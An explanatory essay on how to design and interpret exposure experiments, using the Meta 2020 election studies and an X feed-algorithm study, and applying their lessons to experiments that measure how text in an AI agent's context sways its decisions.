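People whose feeds were changed still used Facebook, so we can learn little from these results about the effect of Facebook as a whole. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% for staying off it for the six weeks before the election, and $25 to the rest, the control group, for staying off it for only the first week. The comparison covers the last five weeks, because both groups were supposed to be absent in the first. During those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a given day, compared with 15–20% of the treated group.

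The published estimates are complier effects of leaving entirely, and multiplying them by roughly 0.83 gives the intention-to-treat effects. Leaving Facebook changed affective polarization by −0.031 SD (−0.062 to −0.000), and leaving Instagram changed it by −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither estimate was significant after correction. The researchers ruled out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD for either platform.

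Deactivation did reduce an index of political participation, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Part of this drop is almost automatic, since people can't post on a platform they have left. In the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD and 0.041 SD, respectively. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Trump, by an amount equal to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden, but this estimate narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

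People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on knowledge of recent news. They were 0.042 SD better at telling true stories from circulating falsehoods, though this increase was not significant after correction. For example, they were less likely to know that Pope Francis had supported same-sex civil unions, but also less likely to believe the false claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The overall knowledge index, which also covers candidates' positions, changed by only −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003). The loss of news knowledge seems reliable, since *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports the same loss in a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election.

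The narrowest experiment changed only political advertising. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta removed all political ads from some users' feeds and replaced them with other ads, so the total number of ads stayed the same. Without this change, the average Facebook user would have seen 23 political ads a week and the median user only nine, alongside about 1,900 posts for the average user. The experiment ended on November 3 because Meta then stopped showing political ads to anyone.

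The researchers ruled out effects larger than 0.043 SD on both kinds of polarization, knowledge, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election. A large effect on attitudes would have been surprising, because most of the presidential ads reached people who already supported the candidate, and 46% of the ads asked for donations while 26% tried to persuade. The ads may still have been worth the money, since the data are compatible with as many as 30 extra net votes per $1,000 of presidential advertising. An earlier study of television ads estimated about six.

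The table uses the results for affective polarization because all five experiments measured it.

| Treatment | Participants | Length | Change in exposure | Change in use | Affective polarization, SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 23,000 Facebook, 21,000 Instagram | 3 months | Facebook: political content 13.5% → 15.5%, untrustworthy sources 2.6% → 4.5% | Time down 21% (Facebook), 11% (Instagram) | Facebook 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03); Instagram 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
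| No reshares | Facebook users from the pool of 75,276 | 3 months | Political news 6.2% → 2.5% | Time down 5% | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded content 53.7% → 36.2% | No detectable change in time | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.02) |
| Leaving the platform | 19,857 Facebook, 15,585 Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 for controls | No feed while away | Daily use down about 83% | Facebook −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00); Instagram −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00) |
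| No political ads | 36,906 Facebook, 25,925 Instagram | 6 weeks | Political ads per week: 23 → 0 (Facebook), 6 → 0 (Instagram) | No significant change in political engagement | Effects above 0.043 ruled out |

Most of these experiments greatly changed what people saw, and two greatly changed how much time they spent on the platforms. In the experiment on like-minded sources, exposure to those sources changed by 0.77 SD, while seven of the eight attitude estimates were no larger than 0.03 SD.

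### A chronological feed is a bundle

Switching off the ranking in the chronological experiment simultaneously changed the order of posts, their sources, the share of political posts, the share from untrustworthy sources, the level of civility and the time people spent on the platforms. Some of these changes may increase polarization while others reduce it. The experiment measured only their combined effect, so it isn't a clean test of whether ranking itself polarizes people.

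In an invented example, a ranked feed contains 30 political posts and 8 uncivil ones a day, and a chronological feed contains 36 and 4. Each political post adds 0.2 points to a user's affective polarization, and each uncivil post adds 0.3. Switching to the chronological feed then has no net effect, because the six extra political posts add 1.2 points and the four missing uncivil posts subtract 1.2. A researcher who compared only the two feeds might conclude that neither kind of content matters. But a platform that removed four of the eight uncivil posts from the ranked feed and changed nothing else would reduce polarization by 1.2 points.

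With four groups, the researcher could see both effects. If users of the ranked feed averaged 50 points, those who got only the extra political posts would average 51.2, those who got only the reduction in uncivil posts would average 48.8, and those who got both changes would average 50.

The knowledge results from the deactivation experiment look like a case of partial cancellation. For polarization, large effects that cancel out seem less likely, because the experiments changed the feed in different ways. The share of political content rose with the chronological feed and fell without reshares, and so did the amount of untrustworthy content. If either kind of content had a large effect on polarization, other changes to the feed would have had to offset it almost exactly in both experiments, in opposite directions. The advertising experiment, which changed little besides the political ads,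 also found no effect. This argument is weaker for civility, which improved in both the chronological and the like-minded experiments, and it cannot rule out small effects that cancel.

The word "chronological" does not fully define the treatment either. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that the result depends on which posts are eligible for the feed. A newest-first feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently from one that also includes everything from groups and pages. Facebook also made emergency changes to its normal algorithm around the election, so the ranked feed was not a fixed treatment.

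### What could explain the null results

The researchers who ran the like-minded experiment proposed that politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and that Facebook is a small part of all the information they get. The data support both points. Politics made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw and 13.5% of what the average participant saw, so the treatment removed only about three to seven like-minded political posts a day, depending on which figure is used. People who left Facebook or Instagram still reported getting political information from the sources in the survey about 25 times a week, compared with 26 in the control group. These are self-reports, but they suggest that even leaving the platform did not greatly reduce the political information people got.

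Another of their explanations is that persuasion is especially hard during a presidential campaign, when most people have already heard the arguments. Allcott and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. That fits the explanation, but the surveys also asked about different issues, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Repeating the 2020 experiments in a politically quiet year would be a better test.

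The data provide much less evidence about the effects of longer exposure. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may be too short, and five weeks is shorter still. The like-minded experiment found no difference between new and long-standing Facebook users. This is only weak evidence against a slow build-up, because neither group had the altered feed for more than three months. The researchers also warned that adding like-minded content might increase polarization more than removing it reduces polarization, but they chose not to test an increase for ethical reasons.

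Guess and colleagues also raised the possibility that the participants' friends still used ranked feeds. If so, participants whose own ranking was off could still receive posts that their friends had seen in ranked feeds and shared. No experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals can rule this out.

Meta publicly claimed more than the experiments support. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, on the first four papers in 2023. Clegg said they strengthened the case that there was little evidence that social media causes harmful polarization or has any real effect on "key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". The experiments show only that these particular changes did not produce large changes in attitudes within three months. Clegg's claim about behavior looks weaker since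 the 2024 deactivation results, which showed that leaving Facebook clearly reduced online political participation.

The experiments also can't show whether social media contributed to polarization over the years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, a fellow at the Integrity Institute, argues that the experiments were too small to test this, although he sees other reasons to doubt that the contribution was substantial. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If Facebook caused all of the recent growth, and five weeks off Facebook undid exactly five weeks' worth of it, the effect would be roughly 0.002 SD, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. A null result from an experiment this short therefore doesn't rule out a large long-run effect.

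### Changing one property of an agent's context

An experiment on an AI agent can easily have the same bundling problem. Suppose an experimenter tests whether a search engine's ranking influences an agent's advice on a proposed tax by giving half of the runs the newest results instead of the top-ranked ones. In those runs, the agent reads more news reports and fewer reference pages, the texts are shorter, and a larger share of them oppose the tax. If the agent's advice stays the same, the experimenter can't tell whether these differences had no effect or canceled each other out.

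The first step in fixing this is to record what entered the agent's context. For every run, the experimenter can log the number of pages, their length, their sources and how many favor each side, and compare the groups before looking at the advice. The log may show that the agent never received the treatment. In the like-minded experiment, a server fault let some of the like-minded posts back into the treated group's feeds on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day. The researchers detected this because they had measured exposure daily. With an agent, a page may fail to load, or the software may cut off a long document before the relevant passage, and the experiment's plan would not show either problem.

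The advertising experiment is a good model for the next step, because Meta replaced the political ads instead of deleting them. If an experimenter deletes two of ten pages that favor the tax, the agent gets less support for the tax and also less text. Replacing them with two neutral pages of the same length, from the same kind of source and in the same positions, mainly changes the balance of opinion. To study tone, the experimenter can rewrite a single page in a calm version and an angry one. Someone then has to check that both versions contain the same facts, since angry writing tends to drop qualifications.

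If two properties might interact, the experimenter can cross them, as Guo and Cui did with evidence and pressure. Here that takes four versions of the context, in which the pages are either calm or angry and the majority is either for or against the tax. By comparing them, the experimenter can measure the effect of each property and whether tone matters more when the majority is on one side of the tax than on the other. Meta could not easily have done this with real posts, because the angry posts in a feed also differ from the calm ones in topic and source.

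An agent that is free to search may also respond to the treatment by changing what it reads. When it finds few pages in favor of the tax, it may look for more, much as Facebook users engaged more with the like-minded posts that remained in their feeds. The experimenter should therefore log the pages supplied to the agent separately from those it found itself. The pages it found are partly a result of the treatment, so adjusting for them as if they were a difference that existed beforehand can remove part of the treatment's effect from the estimate.

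Sometimes the experimenter wants to test the whole bundle. A company deciding whether to give its agents a different search engine needs to know the total effect of the switch, including every change in sources, length and tone. But if the new engine makes the advice worse, the company can't tell from the total effect which of those changes to reverse.

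## What the exposed group is compared with

An experiment measures an effect as the difference between the treatment and a comparison condition, which is what subjects who don't get the treatment experience instead. Suppose people average 50 points of affective polarization with a chronological feed, 50 with a ranked feed that suppresses false stories, and 52 with a ranked feed that doesn't. A researcher who compares the chronological feed with the first ranked feed will find that switching to it has no effect. A researcher who compares it with the second will find that switching lowers polarization by two points. Both are right about the switch they studied. Critics of the 2020 Facebook experiments argue that those results have a similar problem, because Meta altered the ranked feed while the experiments were running.

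### The emergency changes at Facebook

Around the 2020 election, Meta introduced temporary measures, known as "break the glass" measures, against false claims about voting. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report 63 emergency changes to the news feed algorithm in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The chronological feed experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so the comparison group's feed changed partway through. Guess and colleagues did not report this change in their paper.

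To estimate the effect of the changes, Bagchi and colleagues used Meta data on how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles. They kept links that users had shared at least 100 times, and classed an outlet as untrustworthy if the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scored its factual reporting as mixed or worse. They tracked weekly totals for the year around the experiment. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of that period. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

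Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that a considerable part of this gap may be due to the temporary changes. In the abstract of their published *Science* letter, they wrote more firmly that the changes "systematically reduced" misinformation in the comparison group.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain between a fifth and a half of the gap. Set the amount of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the ranked feed at 59. If the changes cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, without them. But the drop began on election day and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which lowers that estimate to about 68. Facebook's ordinary algorithm would then still have shown people 22–32%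 less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing one period with another. People may have read more mainstream news after the election for reasons unrelated to Meta. If the supply of false stories rose at the same time, the measures removed more than 24%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two reports against them.

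Better evidence that the measures had a large effect comes from Meta's own project. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examined about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false got about 50 million views a day in July and almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, fell again in late November and rose in December, after Meta began to withdraw the measures. Lazer told Northeastern University that misinformation doesn't normally fall to near zero right before an election, but that Facebook "pulled many switches" and nobody can tell which ones mattered.

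The dispute depends heavily on which emergency measures caused the drop. When Facebook lowers a post's rank, only people with a ranked feed see less of it. When Facebook deletes a post or stops people from resharing it, the post disappears from chronological feeds as well. As far as González-Bailón and colleagues could tell, the ranking rules did not change significantly, and they attribute the drop mainly to moderation. If they are right, the emergency measures distorted the gap between the two feeds less than Bagchi and colleagues suggest, although both feeds would have been unusual. The question remains unresolved because Meta did not give the academics the further details they asked for.

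Guess and colleagues replied that the measures limit how far their findings generalize but don't make the experiment invalid. They are right about validity, because the experiment assigned feeds at random and both groups lived through the same weeks, so the later differences between them still measure the effect of the assignment. The experiment compared a chronological feed with the feed Facebook ran that autumn, and Guess and colleagues had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results.

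Bagchi and colleagues are right that readers needed to know what that feed was. The paper's abstract reported that the chronological feed increased untrustworthy content. Most people would take this as a finding about Facebook's normal algorithm, for which the published figure is probably too large.

The emergency changes are less of a problem for the null result on polarization. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked feed, and by the calculation above they would have made up at most 3.4% without the changes. They made up about 4.4% of the chronological feed, and the group that saw it was not detectably more polarized. An extra 0.8% of the ranked feed is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, unless something else about the chronological feed masked the influence of untrustworthy content.

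*Science* published an editorial on the dispute, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). Thorp, the editor in chief, said in an interview that the paper did not need a correction, but that with another election coming, people who cite it should know about the concerns. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes the interview and Meta's response that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study.

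### Depending on the platform for the comparison

Meta ran the comparison feed, and the academics depended on the company to tell them what was in it. They had negotiated real safeguards. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Wagner, the project's observer, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that Meta's executives were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. The academics also hired their own press team and refused to meet Meta's.

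These rules protected the analysis and the writing but gave the academics much less control over information. They had turned down temporary jobs at Meta to stay independent, so they could not access the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The academics once asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta declined. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether the earlier refusal reflected reticence or a misunderstanding.

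Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not want future projects to copy it. He noted that some academics had initially wanted to invent new versions of the feed, but Meta would not allow it. The experiments could therefore compare the existing feed only with changes Meta was willing to make. A third group whose ranking Meta had frozen on September 23 would have largely settled the later dispute, though Meta might reasonably have refused to withhold protections against false voting claims from anyone.

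Meta had an obvious other reason to make the emergency changes, and none of this is evidence that it made them to influence the study. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could in future improve its algorithm only while it knows researchers are watching. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, and they can't easily repeat an experiment to check. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) notes that experiments on platform features usually need the platform's cooperation, which it rarely gives. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that Meta had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024.

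The argument about the project's independence has continued. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over data, but deny letting Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that the studies relied on Meta's classifiers, which other researchers cannot reproduce, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The second objection is easier to address, since researchers can describe known changes to the comparison condition even when they can't measure their effects.

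### Passive exposure in language models

An experimenter who studies AI agents can write the comparison condition instead of accepting whatever a platform is running. Zheng and colleagues did this to study what they call passive exposure, in which a model encounters a text while doing a task, without being told to agree with it.

Their main experiment has 24 everyday decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts center has a new way of folding 80 sets of greeting cards, and the model must choose between trying it on ten sets first and using it on all of them. Before the question, the model reads an invented insurer's report about industrial workshops that adopted new procedures. In the negative version, procedures that looked fine at first caused defects later in the run, while in the positive version they stayed reliable. Both versions state that the records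 come from unrelated processes and are not recommendations.

The comparison condition was the same question without any report. Zheng and colleagues tested five open-weight models and three commercial ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7). They varied the prompt format and the order of the options, and took ten answers to each prompt. Without a report, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. Reports of failure lowered this by 24.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.5 to 35.7), and reports of success raised it by 25.3 points (16.7 to 34.6). All eight models mostly chose the cautious option after reports of failure and the less cautious one after reports of success.

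It's debatable whether these shifts are mistakes. If new procedures in many workshops fail only after long use, that is at least weak evidence for testing a new procedure on ten sets. Zheng and colleagues' 24 shopping tasks avoid this doubt because each has a single correct answer. For example, a shopper might need the cheapest charger that delivers at least 65 watts. If charger A delivers 65 watts for A$49 and charger B delivers 60 watts for A$44, charger A is correct, regardless of any reviews of charger B's neat packaging. Reviews that praised the wrong product or criticized the right one raised the five open-weight models' average probability of a wrong choice from 9.1% to 19.9%.

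The models' choices depended much more on which product the reviews discussed than on what the reviews said about it. Moving the reviews from the right product to the wrong one raised the probability of a wrong choice by 16.9 percentage points, while replacing criticism with praise raised a product's chance of being chosen by only 2.2 points. An experimenter who compared only praise with criticism would have concluded that the models mostly ignored irrelevant reviews. Detecting the larger effect requires a comparison with no reviews or with reviews of the other product.

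### What neutral text adds

A model that reads a persuasive text also reads more words, and has more of its context taken up by the topic, than a model that reads nothing. Zheng and colleagues used 15 decisions about housing, energy and work, with real Reddit comments in favor of each option. To separate the effect of persuasion from the effects of length and topic, they also tested neutral passages, some on the topic (such as definitions of workplace terms) and some on unrelated subjects (such as baking or astronomy).

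For the work decisions, neutral passages on the topic raised the probability of choosing remote work by 7.87 points compared with no text. The confidence interval runs from −2.19 to 16.61 and there were only five such passages, so this may be chance. But the choice of baseline greatly changes the estimated effects of the opinions:

| Compared with | Effect of comments for remote work | Effect of comments for office work | Sum |
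|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 20.0 points | 7.8 points | 27.8 points |
| Neutral text, other topic | 18.3 points | 9.5 points | 27.8 points |
| Neutral text, same topic | 12.2 points | 15.7 points | 27.8 points |

The comments for remote work look two and a half times as persuasive as those for office work when both are compared with no text, but slightly less persuasive when both are compared with neutral text on the same topic. An experimenter who used only one baseline could easily report that models are biased toward remote work or that they are not, depending on which baseline they chose.

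The sum stays the same because the baseline cancels out. Let $r_+$ be the probability of choosing remote work after a comment in favor of it, $r_-$ the probability after a comment for office work, and $b$ the probability in any comparison condition. The two effects add up to

$$(r_+ - b) + (b - r_-) = r_+ - r_-$$

This difference between opposing texts was 55.5 points for housing and 39.9 for energy. It is the most reliable measure of how far a model's choice follows the direction of a text, but it can't show which of the two texts caused the difference. It can also miss an influence that both texts share, as the product reviews show.

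An agent study therefore needs at least three comparisons:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Persuasive text against no text | The total effect of adding the text, including its length, its topic and whatever it mentions |
| Persuasive text against neutral text of equal length on the same topic | The effect of the text's position and arguments, beyond that of reading about the topic |
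| Text for one side against matched text for the other | How strongly the outcome follows the text's direction, whatever the baseline |

Zheng and colleagues did not include a neutral report in the decision tasks, which leaves some results ambiguous. Reports of failure moved GPT-5.6 Sol by 50 points and reports of success by only 17. The model may respond more to bad news, or reading any long report may make it more cautious, which would add to the effect of failure reports and subtract from the effect of success reports. A neutral report of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. For the eight models together, the two shifts are almost equal, so the general effect of reading a report was probably small on average.

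Their test of factual judgments has a similar gap. The five open models accepted false claims about wind energy 14% of the time without extra text, and 28% after reading closely analogous passages on other subjects. For instance, before judging the false claim that turbine gearboxes need an oil change every 500 hours, a model read about a sawmill conveyor that needed frequent changes of gearbox fluid. The comparison with no text can't show whether the analogy caused the increase or whether any passage would have. Acceptance of true claims stayed at 89%, which is evidence against a general tendency to accept more claims, although that rate had little room to rise.

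Neutral text is also hard to write. A passage that defines remote work may prompt an agent to consider it, even if the passage takes no side. Experimenters should use several neutral passages for each topic and compare them with no text before relying on them. If the passages differ widely in their effects, the average will depend heavily on which ones the experimenter chose.

### Testing safeguards and keeping the set-up fixed

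A safeguard can change how models behave in the comparison condition as well as how they respond to the text. The reminder to read critically, for example, made models more cautious even when there was nothing to read. It also left the effect of success reports slightly larger, at 22.9 points instead of 21.5. Zheng and colleagues tested a reminder to remain objective by comparing responses to opposing Reddit comments, so a shift in the baseline could not affect the result. The reminder reduced the difference between the two sides by 15–20% in each topic, leaving most of the influence in place.

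Putting the failure reports in a tool result instead of a user message didn't reliably reduce their effect. The effect fell from 42 points to 10 for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but grew slightly for another model. The message's role, its position and the preceding tool call all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool label itself caused the differences. Developers shouldn't assume that a model will discount text because it came from a tool.

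The same experiments show why the model version, system prompt and tools have to stay the same across conditions. The average effect of failure reports fell by about 7.5 points when Zheng and colleagues took a short instruction to answer only with a letter out of the question and put it in the system prompt. When they let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, the effect of success reports rose from 31 to 55 points. If exposed and unexposed agents had different system prompts or reasoning settings, an experimenter could mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the content.

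Companies also update commercial models, sometimes without changing the name, much as Meta changed its feed during the election. If an experimenter runs the unexposed agents on Monday and the exposed agents on Thursday, and the company updates the model on Wednesday, the result mixes the effect of the content with the effect of the update. This is a worse problem than the one at Facebook, where both groups were studied at the same time. Running the conditions in random order over the same days keeps the comparison fair even if the model changes, though the result is then an average over two models and may not describe either one.

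Using a dated version of the model avoids most of this problem. Tools should be held fixed too, because a live search engine may return different pages on different days. The experimenter can save the search results and pages in advance and give every agent the same copies, apart from the text under study. Running the no-text condition at both the start and end of the experiment is a useful check. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed.

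## Earlier exposure and effects that outlast it

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but it doesn't erase what both groups experienced before the experiment. Many of the people whose feed ranking Meta switched off in 2020 had probably used a ranked feed for years. If those years had changed their opinions or which accounts they followed, three months without ranking might not have reversed those changes. Researchers use the term carry-over for an effect that remains after the exposure ends.

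Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023, X let its users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the Following feed, which was then chronological. The researchers asked participants which feed they already used and then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two, so some people had to switch feeds and the rest kept the one they had.

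### The experiment on X

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed the first survey, and 4,965 of them completed a second one about seven weeks later. They earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and completing the second survey. The researchers had no help from X, so they could not see how its ranking worked or whether it changed during the summer.

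Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The table shows the four resulting groups and their unadjusted answers in the second survey. The policy priorities score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for people who put issues such as inflation, immigration and crime first.

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | People | Republican policy priorities | Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
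|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 626 | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 580 | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 1,841 | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the policy and news questions into one index to avoid testing many outcomes separately. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effects on its parts were similar, at 0.11 SD for policy priorities, 0.08 for the Trump investigations and 0.12 for pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction, which could easily be due to chance. An index of partisanship and affective polarization moved by less than 0.01 SD either way.

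*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the opinion effects small by the usual conventions but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, although conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts available to them in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

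To see what the algorithm changed, the researchers paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The sources changed more. News organizations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feeds and 26.7% of the chronological ones, while political activists and entertainment accounts both made up more of the algorithmic feeds. The treatment therefore changed several things at once, as the chronological feed did on Facebook. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, says in T-invariant's *Social Networks* that separating the loss of news from the shift to the right would require an algorithm that researchers control.

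### Whether the two effects really differ

A significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. Suppose one group's effect is 0.10 SD and another's is 0.06 SD, each with a standard error of 0.045. Only the first is significant, but the gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

Gauthier and colleagues include a formal test of symmetry in their supplement, and the published estimates allow a rough version of it. If switching off exactly reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD. Working back from the published P values, the standard errors are about 0.043 and 0.023, which gives the sum a standard error of

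$$\sqrt{0.043^2+0.023^2}\approx 0.049$$

The sum is 2.9 standard errors from zero, a gap that chance alone would produce about four times in a thousand. The estimate for switching off is also fairly precise, because that comparison involved three times as many people. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so switching off probably undid less than a quarter of the effect of switching on.

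But this calculation compares groups that already differed. The 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might influence both the choice of feed and the response to it.

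The asymmetry therefore has two possible explanations. The algorithm may have changed its regular users long ago in a way that switching it off did not reverse, or it may never have had much influence on people who accept the default. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people's earlier feed as well, which nobody has done on X.

The table fits the first explanation quite well. The three groups that used the algorithm before or during the experiment gave similar answers, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But the same pattern would appear if those 626 people happened to be somewhat more liberal on these questions from the start. The researchers could not check this directly because the first survey covered party and feelings toward the parties but not policy priorities, Trump or Ukraine. The adjustment for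 party and the P value of 0.004 make chance an unlikely explanation, but the result needs replication with more people who start without the algorithm.

People who had to change feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much this could have changed the results if the people who dropped out had unusually extreme views, and concluded that dropout does not explain the results.

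### The effect on people who complied

The 0.12 SD is an intention-to-treat effect. In the second survey, 85.4% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues counted everyone else as having used the other feed. On that assumption, 85.4% of people assigned to the algorithm used it, and so did 14.6% of those assigned to the chronological feed. The assignment changed the feed of about 71% of participants, so the effect on those participants (the complier effect) is 0.124/0.71, or about 0.175 SD.

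This figure also assumes that compliance was the same in all four groups, that people reported it truthfully, that nobody did the opposite of their assignment, and that the assignment influenced opinions only through the feed. The assumption about non-compliers is probably too strict. If they split their time equally between the two feeds, the assignment changed 85% of feed use and the effect is 0.145 SD. The researchers call their own complier estimates very similar to the intention-to-treat effects, and all of these estimates are small.

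### Following as a form of storage

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's influence lasts because users follow accounts it shows them and then keep following them. They could check this for the 2,387 participants who shared their account names. Among former chronological users, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Only 270 of these users switched it on, so the difference is about ten people. Most of the newly followed political accounts belonged to conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

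The researchers then looked at the chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. These are a good test because they depend on the accounts a user follows and not on the ranking. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. If the people who had switched had gone back to the chronological feed the next day, their feeds would have remained more conservative than before.

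Everyone who switched the algorithm on in the experiment was supposed to keep it on until the final survey, and no group was randomly assigned to switch it on and then off. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", and Zhuravskaya describes follows that remained after users returned to the chronological feed. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed and that its regular users kept following the same accounts when they switched it off. Nobody measured whether the new opinions of people who had just switched it on would have lasted after they switched it off.

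Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-directional. The explanation based on users' follows is plausible, but an explanation for a surprising result usually needs a new experiment to test it.

Four academics who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) were mostly favorable. Belén Laspra, a philosopher, repeated the concern about unmeasured traits. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, noted that the effect might grow or fade over time, and that a study of frequent users is weak evidence about people new to X. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thought the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which happened to be more conservative content in that place and year.

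Zhuravskaya concedes that the data can't show whether the algorithm reflects the owner's intentions or simply rewards engagement, and that the researchers make no claim about how long the effects last. T-invariant also asked whether the sample leaned left, since liberal posts were more common even in the algorithmic feeds. Zhuravskaya replied that the sample resembled the X users in a large national election survey, and that an algorithm can move a feed to the right while leaving it left of center.

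### What removal can reveal

A simple model shows why removing a cause may not reveal its effect. Let $y$ be a person's position on the opinion index, and

$$y = a + b\,x + c\,s$$

Here $a$ is the person's position without any influence from the algorithm, $x$ is 1 while the algorithm is on and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if using the algorithm has left a lasting trace and 0 otherwise. The effect $b$ lasts only while the algorithm is on, and $c$ is the effect that remains after it is switched off. For someone with no trace, switching the algorithm on changes both $x$ and $s$, so the effect is $b + c$. For a regular user, who already has the trace, switching it off changes only $x$, so the effect is $-b$. An experiment that only removes the algorithm therefore cannot measure $c$, even with a very large sample.

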